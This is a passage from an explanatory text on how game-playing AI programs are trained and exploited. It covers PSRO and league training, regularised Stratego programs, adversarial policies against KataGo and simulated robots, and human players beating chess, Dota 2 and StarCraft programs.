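Σ pᵢ pⱼ max(φ(i, j), 0),

where pᵢ is policy i's equilibrium probability, φ(i, j) is its score against policy j, and the sum is over all pairs. For ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this comes to 1/3. If each policy beat the next by an average of only 0.2, it would be 1/15, and if one policy beat all the others, it would be zero. The measure ignores unusual policies that simply lose, since an equilibrium gives them no weight.

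Balduzzi and colleagues tested the methods on Blotto, with ten coins and three areas, and on a related game in which players position servers to attract customers. They gave each method the same number of best-response calculations and compared the resulting populations. Rectified Nash did best in both games, while PSRO and fictitious play did about as well as each other. Self-play did worst when they counted only its final policy.

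Much of self-play's disadvantage came from discarding its earlier policies. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept them all, self-play slightly outperformed both PSRO and fictitious play in Blotto, although it came last in the other game. The comparison left out the computation needed to play every pair of policies, and it measured how the populations performed against one another, not against a separately trained attacker.

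Balduzzi and colleagues warn that rectified Nash works badly when a game has many very specific weaknesses. If every policy loses to a trick that works on no other policy, the method can keep adding specialists indefinitely. The Go adversary appears to be a specialist of this kind, at least in its results against people.

### Overfitting to a training partner

A policy can also become too closely adapted to the particular opponents or partners it trains with. Lanctot and colleagues measured this with a test called joint policy correlation. They trained pairs of agents in several separate runs with the same settings, then matched agents from different runs. If D is the average score of agents that trained together and O is the average for agents from different runs, the proportional loss is

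(D − O) / D.

If agents average 30 points with partners from the same training run and 20 with partners from other runs, for example, the loss is one third. An agent that does well only with its own partner has learned both the game and that partner's habits. Lanctot and colleagues found substantial losses in small laser tag games, and smaller ones when they used a form of PSRO.

This test needs no specially trained attacker, but it is much milder than an exploitability test because the unfamiliar opponents come from the same training method and aren't trained to exploit the agent. A large loss reveals a problem, but an agent with only a small loss could still do badly against an opponent trained to beat it.

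### AlphaStar's league

The exploiters that DeepMind used to train AlphaStar in 2019 were part of a larger league. As Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, summarises it, the league has three types of agent:

- Main agents train against themselves and against saved versions of every agent in the league.
- Main exploiters train to beat the main agents.
- League exploiters train against all the saved agents, looking for weaknesses that the league as a whole has in common.

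Only the main agents need to be good all-round players. An exploiter can rely on a single trick, since its purpose is to make the main agents learn a defence. Later attempts to repair KataGo by training it against adversaries follow similar reasoning.

The league chooses opponents through a mixture of self-play and prioritised fictitious self-play, which favours opponents that the agent tends to lose to. Ding used a simple rule of this kind to train a program against the computer-controlled characters in the video game Street Fighter II. The chance of meeting a character was proportional to 1 − p, where p was the program's win rate against it. With win rates of 90%, 50% and 20% against three opponents, the program would meet them in about 7%, 36% and 57% of its games. Under this rule, the program plays few games against opponents it usually beats, but it never drops an opponent unless it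 wins every game against it.

Ding also built a league for two-player Street Fighter II, and a table of results shows it working as intended. One main exploiter beat all the saved versions of a main agent with high probability. The latest version of that main agent had learned to beat this exploiter, along with every other opponent in the league except the main agent on the other side.

A league can still fix only the weaknesses that its exploiters find. The exploiters usually have the same kind of network and learning algorithm as the main agents, so they may have the same gaps. League training also has no equivalent of PSRO's proof, though that proof is of limited help when best responses are approximate. Human players later found ways to beat AlphaStar.

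### Regularised training

Population methods prevent cycling by keeping old opponents. Another approach changes the learning rule so that a single policy can converge. It adds regularisation, here a penalty for becoming too predictable or moving too far from a reference policy.

The earlier learning rule for rock-paper-scissors needs only a small change. After multiplying each probability by e^(η × score), we raise the result to the power 1/(1 + ητ) before rescaling. This makes the probabilities more equal, and τ controls how strongly. Near the even mix, each update now multiplies the policy's distance from it by about

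√(1 + η²/3) / (1 + ητ).

| Step size η | Regularisation τ | Change in distance per update |
|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 0 | +1.5% |
| **0.3** | 0.1 | −1.5% |
| **1** | 0.1 | +5.0% |
| **1** | 0.3 | −11.2% |

With a small step, a little regularisation turns the outward spiral into an inward one. With a large step, the same amount isn't enough.

Regularisation weakens play in other games, because the best policy isn't usually the most random one. Suppose a player has two moves, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. With τ = 1, the rule converges to a policy that chooses the better move only 73% of the time. With τ = 0.1, it chooses the better move more than 99.99% of the time, but a game with cycles would then require smaller updates.

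DeepNash, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2022, applied regularised training to Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. The training penalised DeepNash for moving away from a reference policy. Once learning settled, the resulting policy became the new reference. Repeating this process removes the bias towards any one reference. According to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026), DeepNash trained for two to three months on 1,024 nodes of Google's specialised chips and ranked among the top three players on the Gravon website, but it never consistently outperformed elite human players.

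Ataraxos, a more recent Stratego program, adjusts regularisation and update size together. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes strong regularisation and large updates early in training, and less of both later. Keeping the two in proportion dampens the cycles, as in the table. Reducing both over time lets the program improve quickly at first and still end with a policy that isn't overly random.

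Ataraxos has one network for arranging its pieces, another for moving them and a third for predicting the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it samples several possible arrangements of those hidden pieces, plays out its options under each, and makes one more learning update for that decision only. It can't go through every arrangement because Stratego has more than 10^33 of them, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, according to Infobae, while the researchers estimate that training DeepNash would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at current prices.

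In July 2025, Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom Sokota and colleagues describe as the most decorated Stratego player of all time. The study appeared in *Nature*'s issue of 1 October 2026, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*. If the two had been equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of the 16 decisive games about once in 3,900 matches. The games weren't fully independent, because Niemeijer could change his approach between them.

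The match is more relevant to exploitability than most contests between people and programs. Sokota and colleagues told Niemeijer that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him. They spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare, and paid him a fixed $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. At the 2025 world championship the following month, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against a range of players.

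However, DeepNash's main result is a ranking among human players, and Ataraxos's is a 20-game match against one expert, Niemeijer, whose average score was −0.7 per game. Neither result comes from a dedicated attacker trained against a frozen copy of the program. Such an attacker would play far more than 20 games, and Niemeijer's loss doesn't rule out weaknesses. Regularisation is a good reason to expect fewer weaknesses caused by cycling, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will play well in positions that never came up in training.

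### A comparison of training methods in Street Fighter

Ding's thesis directly compares several of these methods. Ding and three colleagues first published the comparison in 2024. The programs played two-player Street Fighter II from screen images, with both sides playing Ryu. All the methods used the same underlying learning algorithm. The population methods started from a policy trained only against the game's built-in opponent.

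Ding took the policies with the highest Elo ratings from each method, froze them, and trained a separate exploiter against each until the exploiter stopped improving. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for the policy playing on the left of the screen and the second is for the one on the right. The exploiters' win rates are averages over three training runs.

| Training method | Training steps (millions) | Best Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
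|---|---|---|---|
| **Built-in opponent only** | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| **Independent learning** | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| **Independent learning at two speeds** | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| **Fictitious self-play** | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| **PSRO** | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| **League** | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

In independent learning, two policies train against each other's current versions. In the two-speed variant, one policy learns much more slowly than the other, and this provably leads to an equilibrium under certain conditions.

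Ding concludes that methods such as the league and PSRO can make policies more robust, since their policies were less exploitable than one trained only against the built-in opponent. But the improvement is small, and plain independent learning achieved about as much. Averaged over the two sides, the exploiter won 94% of its games against the league's policies, 92.5% against PSRO's and 93.5% against those from independent learning. The results of individual training runs typically varied by up to 5 percentage points, so these differences are too small to rank the three methods.

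In Elo rating, however, the league's best policy on the left was 600 points above the one from independent learning, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 97%. The league had also trained for about 14 times as many steps. Its training made its policies much better against the other programs in the comparison, but hardly any safer against an opponent trained to beat them. Even in ordinary play, only the league's left-hand policy was rated above the game's built-in opponent, which scored 1395 on the left and 1541 on the right.

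The test is somewhat unfair to PSRO and fictitious self-play, because their guarantees apply to a mix of policies. Testing only the highest-rated policy is like testing "always paper" after PSRO has found all three moves in rock-paper-scissors. An exploiter might have won less against the full mix, because it couldn't have predicted which policy it would face. This objection is weaker for the league, whose main agents are supposed to be robust on their own.

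Ding and colleagues also had people play against the trained policies. The policies did some things well, such as defending when a person attacked, but people could still beat them fairly consistently by staying in a defensive posture and using well-timed low kicks.

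## How trained adversaries beat superhuman Go programs

An exploiter that wins more than 90% of its games may be a better player than its victim, especially if people can beat the victim too, as they could in Ding's Street Fighter experiments. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained adversaries that clearly weren't better players, since in two of the games they won without ever standing up.

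### Fights between simulated robots

The victims controlled humanoid robots in a physics simulator. Another team had trained them by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, rewarding it only for winning. The adversary could observe what the victim did but had no access to the victim's network.

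In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A blocker from the original self-play training stopped the runner in 47% of games. The adversary stopped it in 86% by collapsing into contorted positions on the ground. The runner fell over even though the adversary never touched it.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position. They changed nothing else.

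| | Runner can see the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal blocker's win rate** | 47% | 78% |
| **Adversary's win rate** | 86% | 1% |

When the runner couldn't see the adversary, the runner won 99% of the time. If the adversary had been winning by getting in the runner's way, hiding it should have made it more effective, as it did for the normal blocker. This is strong evidence that the adversary wins by creating observations that the runner reacts badly to. The four policies also form a cycle. The adversary beats the runner that can see, which narrowly beats the normal blocker, which beats the runner that can't see, which beats the adversary.

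Unfamiliar behaviour alone isn't enough to beat the runner. A blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move each won less than 1% of games. But in Kick and Defend, a penalty shoot-out, random and motionless opponents won up to half the time, so an adversary's success there is less surprising.

The attack worked less well when falling over meant losing. In sumo wrestling, one adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and its victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. They did even worse, by a wide margin, when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of what they observe. A humanoid's position takes 24 numbers to describe, while the four-legged robot's takes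 15. But a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Further training against the adversary protected the runner only from that adversary. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Training against both opponents preserved more of that ability, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first one had. They used a different method, lying flat on the ground where the runner would trip over them.

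These robots weren't superhuman at anything, and a slight error in balance could make them fall. Go programs choose among separate moves and can look ahead before choosing, so it wasn't obvious that the same approach would work against them.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues let their attacker run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but did not let it read the network's weights. Anyone with a copy of a program has this access, even if the developer keeps its workings secret. KataGo stayed frozen throughout.

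The adversary started with random weights and a much smaller network than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40. Evaluating one position took about one forty-eighth as much computation as it did for KataGo. The adversary's training procedure was KataGo's with three main changes.

The adversary trained by playing against KataGo instead of against itself. It learned only from positions where it was to move, because learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

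The researchers also changed the adversary's search so that, on KataGo's turns, it draws a reply at random from the probabilities KataGo's network gives the moves, instead of looking for the best reply. Suppose a trap wins unless KataGo answers at one particular point, and its network gives that point a probability of 1%. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a search for the best reply would eventually value the trap at −1. The adversary's search values it at 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the adversary sets the trap.

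This model of KataGo is exact only when KataGo plays without search. The researchers also tried a version that runs KataGo's full search at each KataGo turn in the adversary's search tree. That version predicts replies better, but it multiplies the amount of computation by the number of visits KataGo makes, so they used it mainly in smaller tests.

The last change was a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. A randomly initialised network loses almost every game against a strong program and has few wins to learn from, so the adversary began against an early version of KataGo. It moved on to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a threshold, at first 50%. After it reached the latest network, its opponent used more and more search. The adversary could also learn something from the games it lost, because KataGo's training method has the network predict other things besides the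 winner, such as who will own each point on the board.

Timbers and colleagues independently used a similar method, gradually increasing the amount of search during training, to beat a copy of AlphaZero in 65% of games at 800 visits.

### The pass attack

The first successful adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that played without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

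The adversary made a secure territory in one corner of the board and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. A human player would consider those stones dead. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Because the scattered stones were still on the board, KataGo got no points for most of its territory, while the adversary got points for all of its corner.

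In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the 3 in which it didn't pass. After its last move before the end, its network always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when one more pass would make it lose by 86.

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object that people normally remove dead stones before scoring, and that KataGo would have won these games if the players had done so. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on, and that they had switched off the settings that make it pass in a more human way. KataGo's developer estimated that these rules accounted for a few percent of its training games at first and perhaps 10% or 20% later. KataGo did make a real mistake under rules it had trained on, but Lan and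 colleagues are right that the mistake reveals little about how well it plays Go as people play it.

This attack was also easy to prevent. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until its only legal moves left were inside territory that was provably its own. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The rule made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. Without search, the restricted version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unrestricted one.

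The rule restricting passes created a new weakness, because passing is sometimes the best move. In a standoff called a seki, for example, whichever player moves first loses stones. Wang and colleagues trained one adversary from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, and it learned to set up such standoffs. In one position, the ordinary KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the version that couldn't pass had to play into the standoff and would lose by 25.5. This adversary consistently beat the restricted KataGo but lost to the ordinary version.

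### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the original attack against the restricted KataGo, again starting from random weights. The curriculum now had 28 stages, from a small early network to the latest one searching 131,072 visits per move.

The adversary's strategy changed several times during training. At first, it beat early KataGo networks by capturing groups in no consistent way. After about 220 million training steps, it had learned to draw KataGo into making one large group with few liberties, surrounded by single stones that KataGo could capture. This beat the latest KataGo network when it played without search, but almost never when it used 4,096 visits of search. From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly used the cyclic attack, in which KataGo forms a ring of stones and the adversary captures the whole ring. It began to win consistently against strong search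 only near 500 million steps, once its traps took more moves to close.

The final adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the restricted KataGo without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits. With the restriction removed, it won 97.3% at 4,096 visits, so it wasn't relying on the rule about passing. The dispute over how to count dead stones doesn't apply either, because the adversary won by capturing stones.

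Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a V100, about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo's latest network. The true share may be lower, because the estimate for KataGo is a minimum. An earlier version of the adversary used only 7.6% and won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary trained on about 1 million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. Much of the computation went into KataGo's searches in the later stages of training.

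### How one game unfolds

A strong Go player on the team analysed a game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, under the restriction on passing.

The adversary's opening was so poor that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary started a small square group in one quarter of the board, which by normal standards was dead. Elsewhere, it played mostly near the edges and let KataGo control the centre. The analyst suspects this helps later, because KataGo can safely ignore many moves in an area where it is already strong.

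At move 74, the adversary began to use its apparently dead stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounded an isolated ring of KataGo's stones in the top left. KataGo was still far ahead and could have saved the ring with a simple move. The analyst thinks even someone who had played for only a few months might have found it. At move 189, KataGo played elsewhere and could no longer save the ring. The game continued for another 109 moves, but KataGo had no chance to recover.

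KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays high long after its position has collapsed. In a typical loss to this adversary, the estimate is over 99% for most of the game, then drops sharply, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. The adversary's own estimates change more slowly and are less extreme. In one exception, KataGo's estimate swung back and forth between moves 248 and 272, during a fight in which the two sides repeatedly recaptured a stone.

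David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that the network has trouble counting the liberties of a ring. Information about a group spreads through the network from each point to its neighbours. In a ring, it can travel all the way round, and the network may then count the same liberties again. It could therefore rate a ring with three liberties as being as safe as a group with many more. This would explain why KataGo fails to respond to the danger for so long, but nobody had confirmed it when Wang and colleagues published their results.

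The analyst examined ten games the adversary lost, and in all of them the adversary had made a ring or something very close to one. In four, it could have captured the ring but didn't. Some of these failures happened because the adversary's search predicted KataGo's replies from the network alone, so it underestimated how well KataGo would defend and delayed the capture. In the other six, KataGo broke through the surrounding stones, although its moves were also consistent with ordinary play by someone far ahead.

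### How much more search helps

The table shows the final adversary's results against the unrestricted KataGo. The adversary always used 600 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **1 (no search)** | 1,000 | 100% |
| **4,096** | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| **1 million** | 50 | 82% |
| **10 million** | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the last figure is compatible with a true win rate of about 58% to 83%, so the table doesn't show that 10 million visits are safer than 1 million. To finish those games in a reasonable time, the researchers also ran 1,024 parts of the search in parallel, which tends to weaken KataGo for a given number of visits. Search on this scale is hardly practical as a defence, because 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

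More search helps in individual positions. The analyst chose ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the adversary, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still win. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

The adversary partly adapted to stronger search by setting deeper traps. In 25 wins by the earlier adversary against 1,600 visits, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 6.4 moves before the ring's capture. In 25 wins by the final adversary against 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and gave it 1 billion visits at its last chance to win. It chose a losing move in all five, so for some of these traps, even a thousand times more search isn't enough. The sample is small, however, and comes only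 from games in which search had already failed.

### Why the adversary isn't simply better at Go

The adversary's losses to a novice and its beginner's grade are the clearest evidence that it isn't simply a stronger player than KataGo.

The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, gives a selection of the adversary's games against KataGo at 4,096 and 10 million visits. The adversary won most of them by around 110 to 140 points. It lost four, by between 127.5 and 282.5 points on a board with 361 points. An evenly matched or stronger player would rarely lose by so much. The adversary gives up most of the board to set its trap, so it has almost nothing left if the trap fails.

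The attack also depends on having room for a ring. During training, the adversary played on boards of many sizes, but it made rings and won only on boards of at least 12 by 12. Giving it more than 600 visits per move didn't improve its results against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and may have made them worse. This suggests that the adversary didn't rely on reading the game well, since a player that did should have benefited from looking further ahead.

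An adversary that beats a stronger version of KataGo can lose to a weaker one. The pass adversary won nearly every game against the latest network playing without search, but by the end of the adversary's training it won only about 22% of games against a weaker network from a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Without search, that older network lost every game to a program that placed stones at random. The adversary had adapted so closely to the latest network that it did much worse than random play against the older one.

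The cyclic adversary's strategy also worked poorly against a very early network. This network often made unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, much as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group under attack. Wang and colleagues' analyst doesn't think it recognized the danger any better than later networks did.

### Results against other Go programs

Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic adversary against two other programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 search visits per move, and ELF OpenGo used 80,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits, which suggests that they were superhuman.

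The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. With so few games, the true win rates could be from about 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and from 1.5% to 8% against ELF OpenGo. Even the low ends are remarkable for a beginner-level player, since the best professionals almost never beat such programs.

The low win rates are further evidence that the adversary isn't a generally strong player. But its wins suggest that the weakness isn't specific to KataGo, perhaps because all three programs use similar networks and learn by self-play. People have since used the cyclic attack to beat several other programs, which is stronger evidence of a shared weakness than the adversary's 13 wins.

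### What changes inside KataGo's network

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the weakness inside KataGo's network. The network passes a position through a long sequence of layers, and each layer they examined produces 256 channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, with one number for each point on the board.

Researchers compared pairs of positions that were almost identical, except that KataGo's stones formed a complete ring in only one of them. They made each pair by changing the colour of one or two stones or by moving a single stone one point, choosing changes that did not affect the best move, the safety of any group or the likely winner. In two of the pairs, many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

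At layer 26, two channels differed across the whole board depending on whether the ring was complete. There was no comparable difference in earlier layers. In a control pair, where something else had already broken the ring, moving a stone had no such effect on these channels. The same channels also differed between the original KataGo network and a later one trained on positions from the cyclic attack.

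This is good evidence that the network responds to the ring itself, because so little else changes within each pair. It is much weaker evidence about what causes KataGo's mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared only three such pairs, plus the control, and they didn't alter the two channels to see whether KataGo would then judge the position correctly. They also found that the later network already differed from the original before layer 26, most clearly from about layer 21, so the two channels may be passing on an error that arises earlier.

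Gleave and colleagues had a more direct test, since they could hide the adversary from the runner and watch the runner recover. There is no equivalent test for KataGo because a program can't play Go while ignoring its opponent's stones.

### Adding harmless stones to a position

Lan and colleagues looked for mistakes in Go programs without training an opponent. They took positions from existing games and added one or two stones that shouldn't matter, such as a stone deep inside territory one player already controls. They then checked whether the program still evaluated the position correctly and chose a good move.

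A strong version of KataGo, running 800 simulations (visits) per move, served as the examiner for determining which stones didn't matter. The added stones could change the examiner's estimated chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points. A move by the program under attack counted as a serious mistake if it lowered the examiner's estimate by at least 50 points. The program also had to have played well in the original position, so the attack couldn't succeed just by finding a position that was already too difficult.

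The examiner can share the victim's weaknesses, especially when both are versions of KataGo. Lan and colleagues therefore gave the examiner the best move from the original position and made it evaluate that move in the altered position.

KataGo was tested on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. The table shows the number of games in which an attack succeeded by adding up to two stones.

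| KataGo's simulations per move | Estimate off by at least 50 points | Serious mistake in its move |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 19 | 19 |
| **5** | 18 | 19 |
| **10** | 18 | 19 |
| **25** | 17 | 19 |
| **50** | 11 | 13 |

The table shows that, with little search, KataGo makes obvious mistakes in some positions very close to those of most normal games. It doesn't show that adding stones usually misleads KataGo, because an attack on a game succeeded if it found a single position that worked, and each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average. Wang and colleagues estimate that with more than 128 visits KataGo is stronger than every human, and even 50 simulations are well below that number.

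Three amateur players checked 100 examples sampled from all the experiments. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and accepted the rest after more thought. They could see that the program's new move was a mistake in every case when it played without search, but in only 70% of cases when it used search, so search seems to remove the most obvious errors first.

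Wang and colleagues criticise the attack as unrealistic. KataGo's network takes recent moves as part of its input, so adding a stone of KataGo's colour implies that KataGo chose to waste a move. An attacker who could force it to do that could also force it to resign. Lan and colleagues' own results partly support this criticism, because they show that the networks rely too heavily on the most recent move. Averaging the network's output over two different orders of the same moves reduced the attack's success rate from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two. Some of the mistakes therefore come from the misleading record rather than the stones, but the record can't explain all of them, since most of the attacks still succeeded.

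Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't guide a program into the positions they found. They knew only of the pass attack when they wrote, and they described beating KataGo under realistic scoring as an open problem, which the cyclic adversary later solved.

### Searching for weak situations in simulated football

Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, introduced MADRID, a method that also changes the situation instead of training an opponent. They tested it on TiZero, a program that learned simulated 11-a-side football over 45 days, largely through self-play.

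MADRID places the ball and the players, apart from the goalkeepers, anywhere on the pitch, and then lets two teams play from there for up to 128 steps. It looks for situations in which some other policy would do better than TiZero. The other policies were 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three bots that come with the game. If V is a team's average result, with 1 for scoring first, 0 for no goal and −1 for conceding, the measure is

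V(other policy against TiZero) − V(TiZero against TiZero).

Suppose an easy bot averages 0.5 against TiZero from a certain position, while TiZero averages −0.25 from the same position against a copy of itself. The difference is 0.75, so TiZero makes mistakes there that even the bot avoids. Samvelyan and colleagues call this difference an estimate of regret, the gap between TiZero's result and the best possible one. The estimate is a lower bound because the best possible policy would do at least as well as the bot.

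MADRID searches for a variety of weaknesses by dividing the pitch into 160 areas and storing the situation with the highest estimated regret for TiZero found so far for each combination of ball area and comparison policy. It repeatedly picks a stored situation, moves the players and ball slightly, and keeps the new version if TiZero's estimated regret is higher. With 51 policies, this can produce up to 8,160 situations.

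Samvelyan and colleagues report that TiZero often played poorly near the opponent's goal, made offside errors and sometimes scored own goals. Weaker policies did better than TiZero in some of these situations. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which includes a later account of the work, describes TiZero's poor finishing and offside errors as previously unnoticed.

Any one of these estimates may be too high. The football simulator involves chance, and MADRID averages only four repetitions of each situation. Because it keeps the highest estimate it finds, it will tend to keep situations in which TiZero was unlucky as well as those in which it played badly. Replaying the selected situations would correct for this. Repeated errors of the same kind, such as running offside, are more convincing evidence of a weakness than a single high score.

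### What each attack assumes

The four attacks give the attacker different powers, so their success rates aren't comparable.

| | What the attacker controls | What it uses from the victim | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gleave and colleagues** | The opponent's actions | The victim's actions | Winning the game |
| **Wang and colleagues** | The opponent's legal moves | The network's output on any position | Winning the game |
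| **Lan and colleagues** | One or two extra stones | The program's move or estimate on any position | A serious error in one position |
| **Samvelyan and colleagues** | The starting places of players and ball | The victim's play from any situation | Another policy doing better |

Only the first two attacks give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability in the normal game, because their adversaries have to reach a winning position through their own play. A mistake that Lan and colleagues or MADRID find may never matter in a normal game if no opponent can create the situation. In Zhou and Riis's terms, Lan and colleagues' method and MADRID test whether a program is an expert, which plays well in every legal position, while a trained adversary tests whether it is even a champion.

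Testing individual positions is still useful, because it can reveal mistakes that an adversary would take a long time to learn to exploit. Wang and colleagues began their project with such a position, which one of them had built by hand. Black has several separate groups and only needs to connect them to win. Whenever White plays between two of the groups, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any other pair. When KataGo plays both sides from this position, Black loses 40% of the time. The position looks nothing like a real game, but before the team had any adversary that could beat KataGo, it showed them that KataGo could fail at something easy for people.

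## How human players find and use weaknesses

The cyclic adversary played about a million games while it learned to beat KataGo. A person can play only a tiny fraction of that, but can guess why a program made a mistake and plan the next game around it. This works best against a program that doesn't learn between games, because the program will still have the same weakness after the player tries an odd idea, loses, and adjusts it for another attempt.

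Sharing results helps even more. Suppose each odd idea has a 1% chance of revealing a weakness. One player who tries ten ideas has about a 10% chance of finding a weakness. If 100 players each try ten different ideas and share their results, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and the rest can copy the method.

The most useful discoveries are strategies that work from many different positions, because they don't depend on the program repeating its earlier moves.

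### Anti-computer chess

Chess players looked for weaknesses in programs long before programs learned by self-play. In November 2003, former world champion Garry Kasparov played four games in New York against X3D Fritz, a conventional program that combined search with evaluation rules written by people. He lost the second game. In the third, he blocked the centre with pawns early and slowly advanced on one side of the board. Fritz needed to push its own pawns on the other side, but it moved its pieces back and forth instead. Its operators resigned after 45 moves, and the match ended 2–2.

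A program like Fritz plays best when captures and threats will soon decide the game. In a blocked position, a plan can take 20 moves to produce anything, which was further than Fritz could search. Kasparov deliberately chose a type of position where the program's main advantage was of little use. He was also one of the strongest players in history, so his win doesn't show that a weaker player could have done the same.

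### The one-on-one Dota 2 bot

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the Ancient, the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along three lanes between the bases, and towers defend each lane. In a one-on-one version, a player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower.

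OpenAI trained a bot for the one-on-one game, mainly through self-play. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), it won 26 of 27 games against six current and former professionals in August 2017. One of them, Sumail, lost all six of his games and called the bot unbeatable. (The total excludes his games against the previous day's version, in which he went 2–1.)

The one loss was to a professional called Pajkatt. He bought a magic wand, an item that restores health, unusually early in the game. He then tempted the bot into a fight and used the wand to heal himself during it. OpenAI says the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI had trained it with a few dozen chosen combinations of items, and added this one after the loss.

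Self-play can teach a bot to counter a baiting tactic if that tactic is available in training. Two days after Pajkatt's win, OpenAI noticed that a new version was losing a lot of health at the start of each game to make its opponent attack too aggressively. With further self-play, the bot learned to counter this trick. It couldn't have learned to counter Pajkatt's trick this way, because neither side in its training games could buy the items he used.

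OpenAI then set up the bot at The International, the game's annual world championship, where visitors played over 1,000 games and tried to beat it by any means possible. They found three methods:

- A player attracted the bot's creeps as soon as they appeared and led dozens of them around the map. The bot's tower eventually fell.
- A player bought two items that gave a large advantage in speed, killed the bot early, and used the lead to kill it again.
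- A few very good players killed the bot at the start by landing three to five ranged attacks in quick succession.

The first method is the clearest exploit, because nobody would normally play that way. The third takes a lot of skill and may simply be better play. OpenAI doesn't report how many games people won, so we can't calculate a win rate.

More varied training seems to have helped against at least one person. OpenAI (2018) reports that a tester who had kept beating its one-on-one bot began to lose after the company made the bot's training more varied.

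### MaNa's win over AlphaStar

*OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions* (OpenAI, 2019) notes that OpenAI Five and DeepMind's AlphaStar had both beaten professionals in private before losing live matches. AlphaStar's private wins included a 5–0 defeat of the StarCraft II professional Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa. MaNa then beat AlphaStar in a single live game in January 2019.

MaNa repeatedly flew a transport carrying two powerful ground units into AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar turned its whole army around to defend, and he flew the units out before the army arrived. AlphaStar's army spent several minutes going back and forth while MaNa built up a larger one. A good human player would probably have left a few units at home or built an aircraft to shoot down the transport.

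MaNa never played the same agent twice, because DeepMind used a different one in each game. He noticed the mistake during the live game and kept provoking it. But the live agent had trained for only about a week, and it had to move a camera around the map, as people do, while the earlier agents could see all visible parts of the map at once. One game can't show whether the agents that won 5–0 would have made the same mistake.

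### The OpenAI Five Arena

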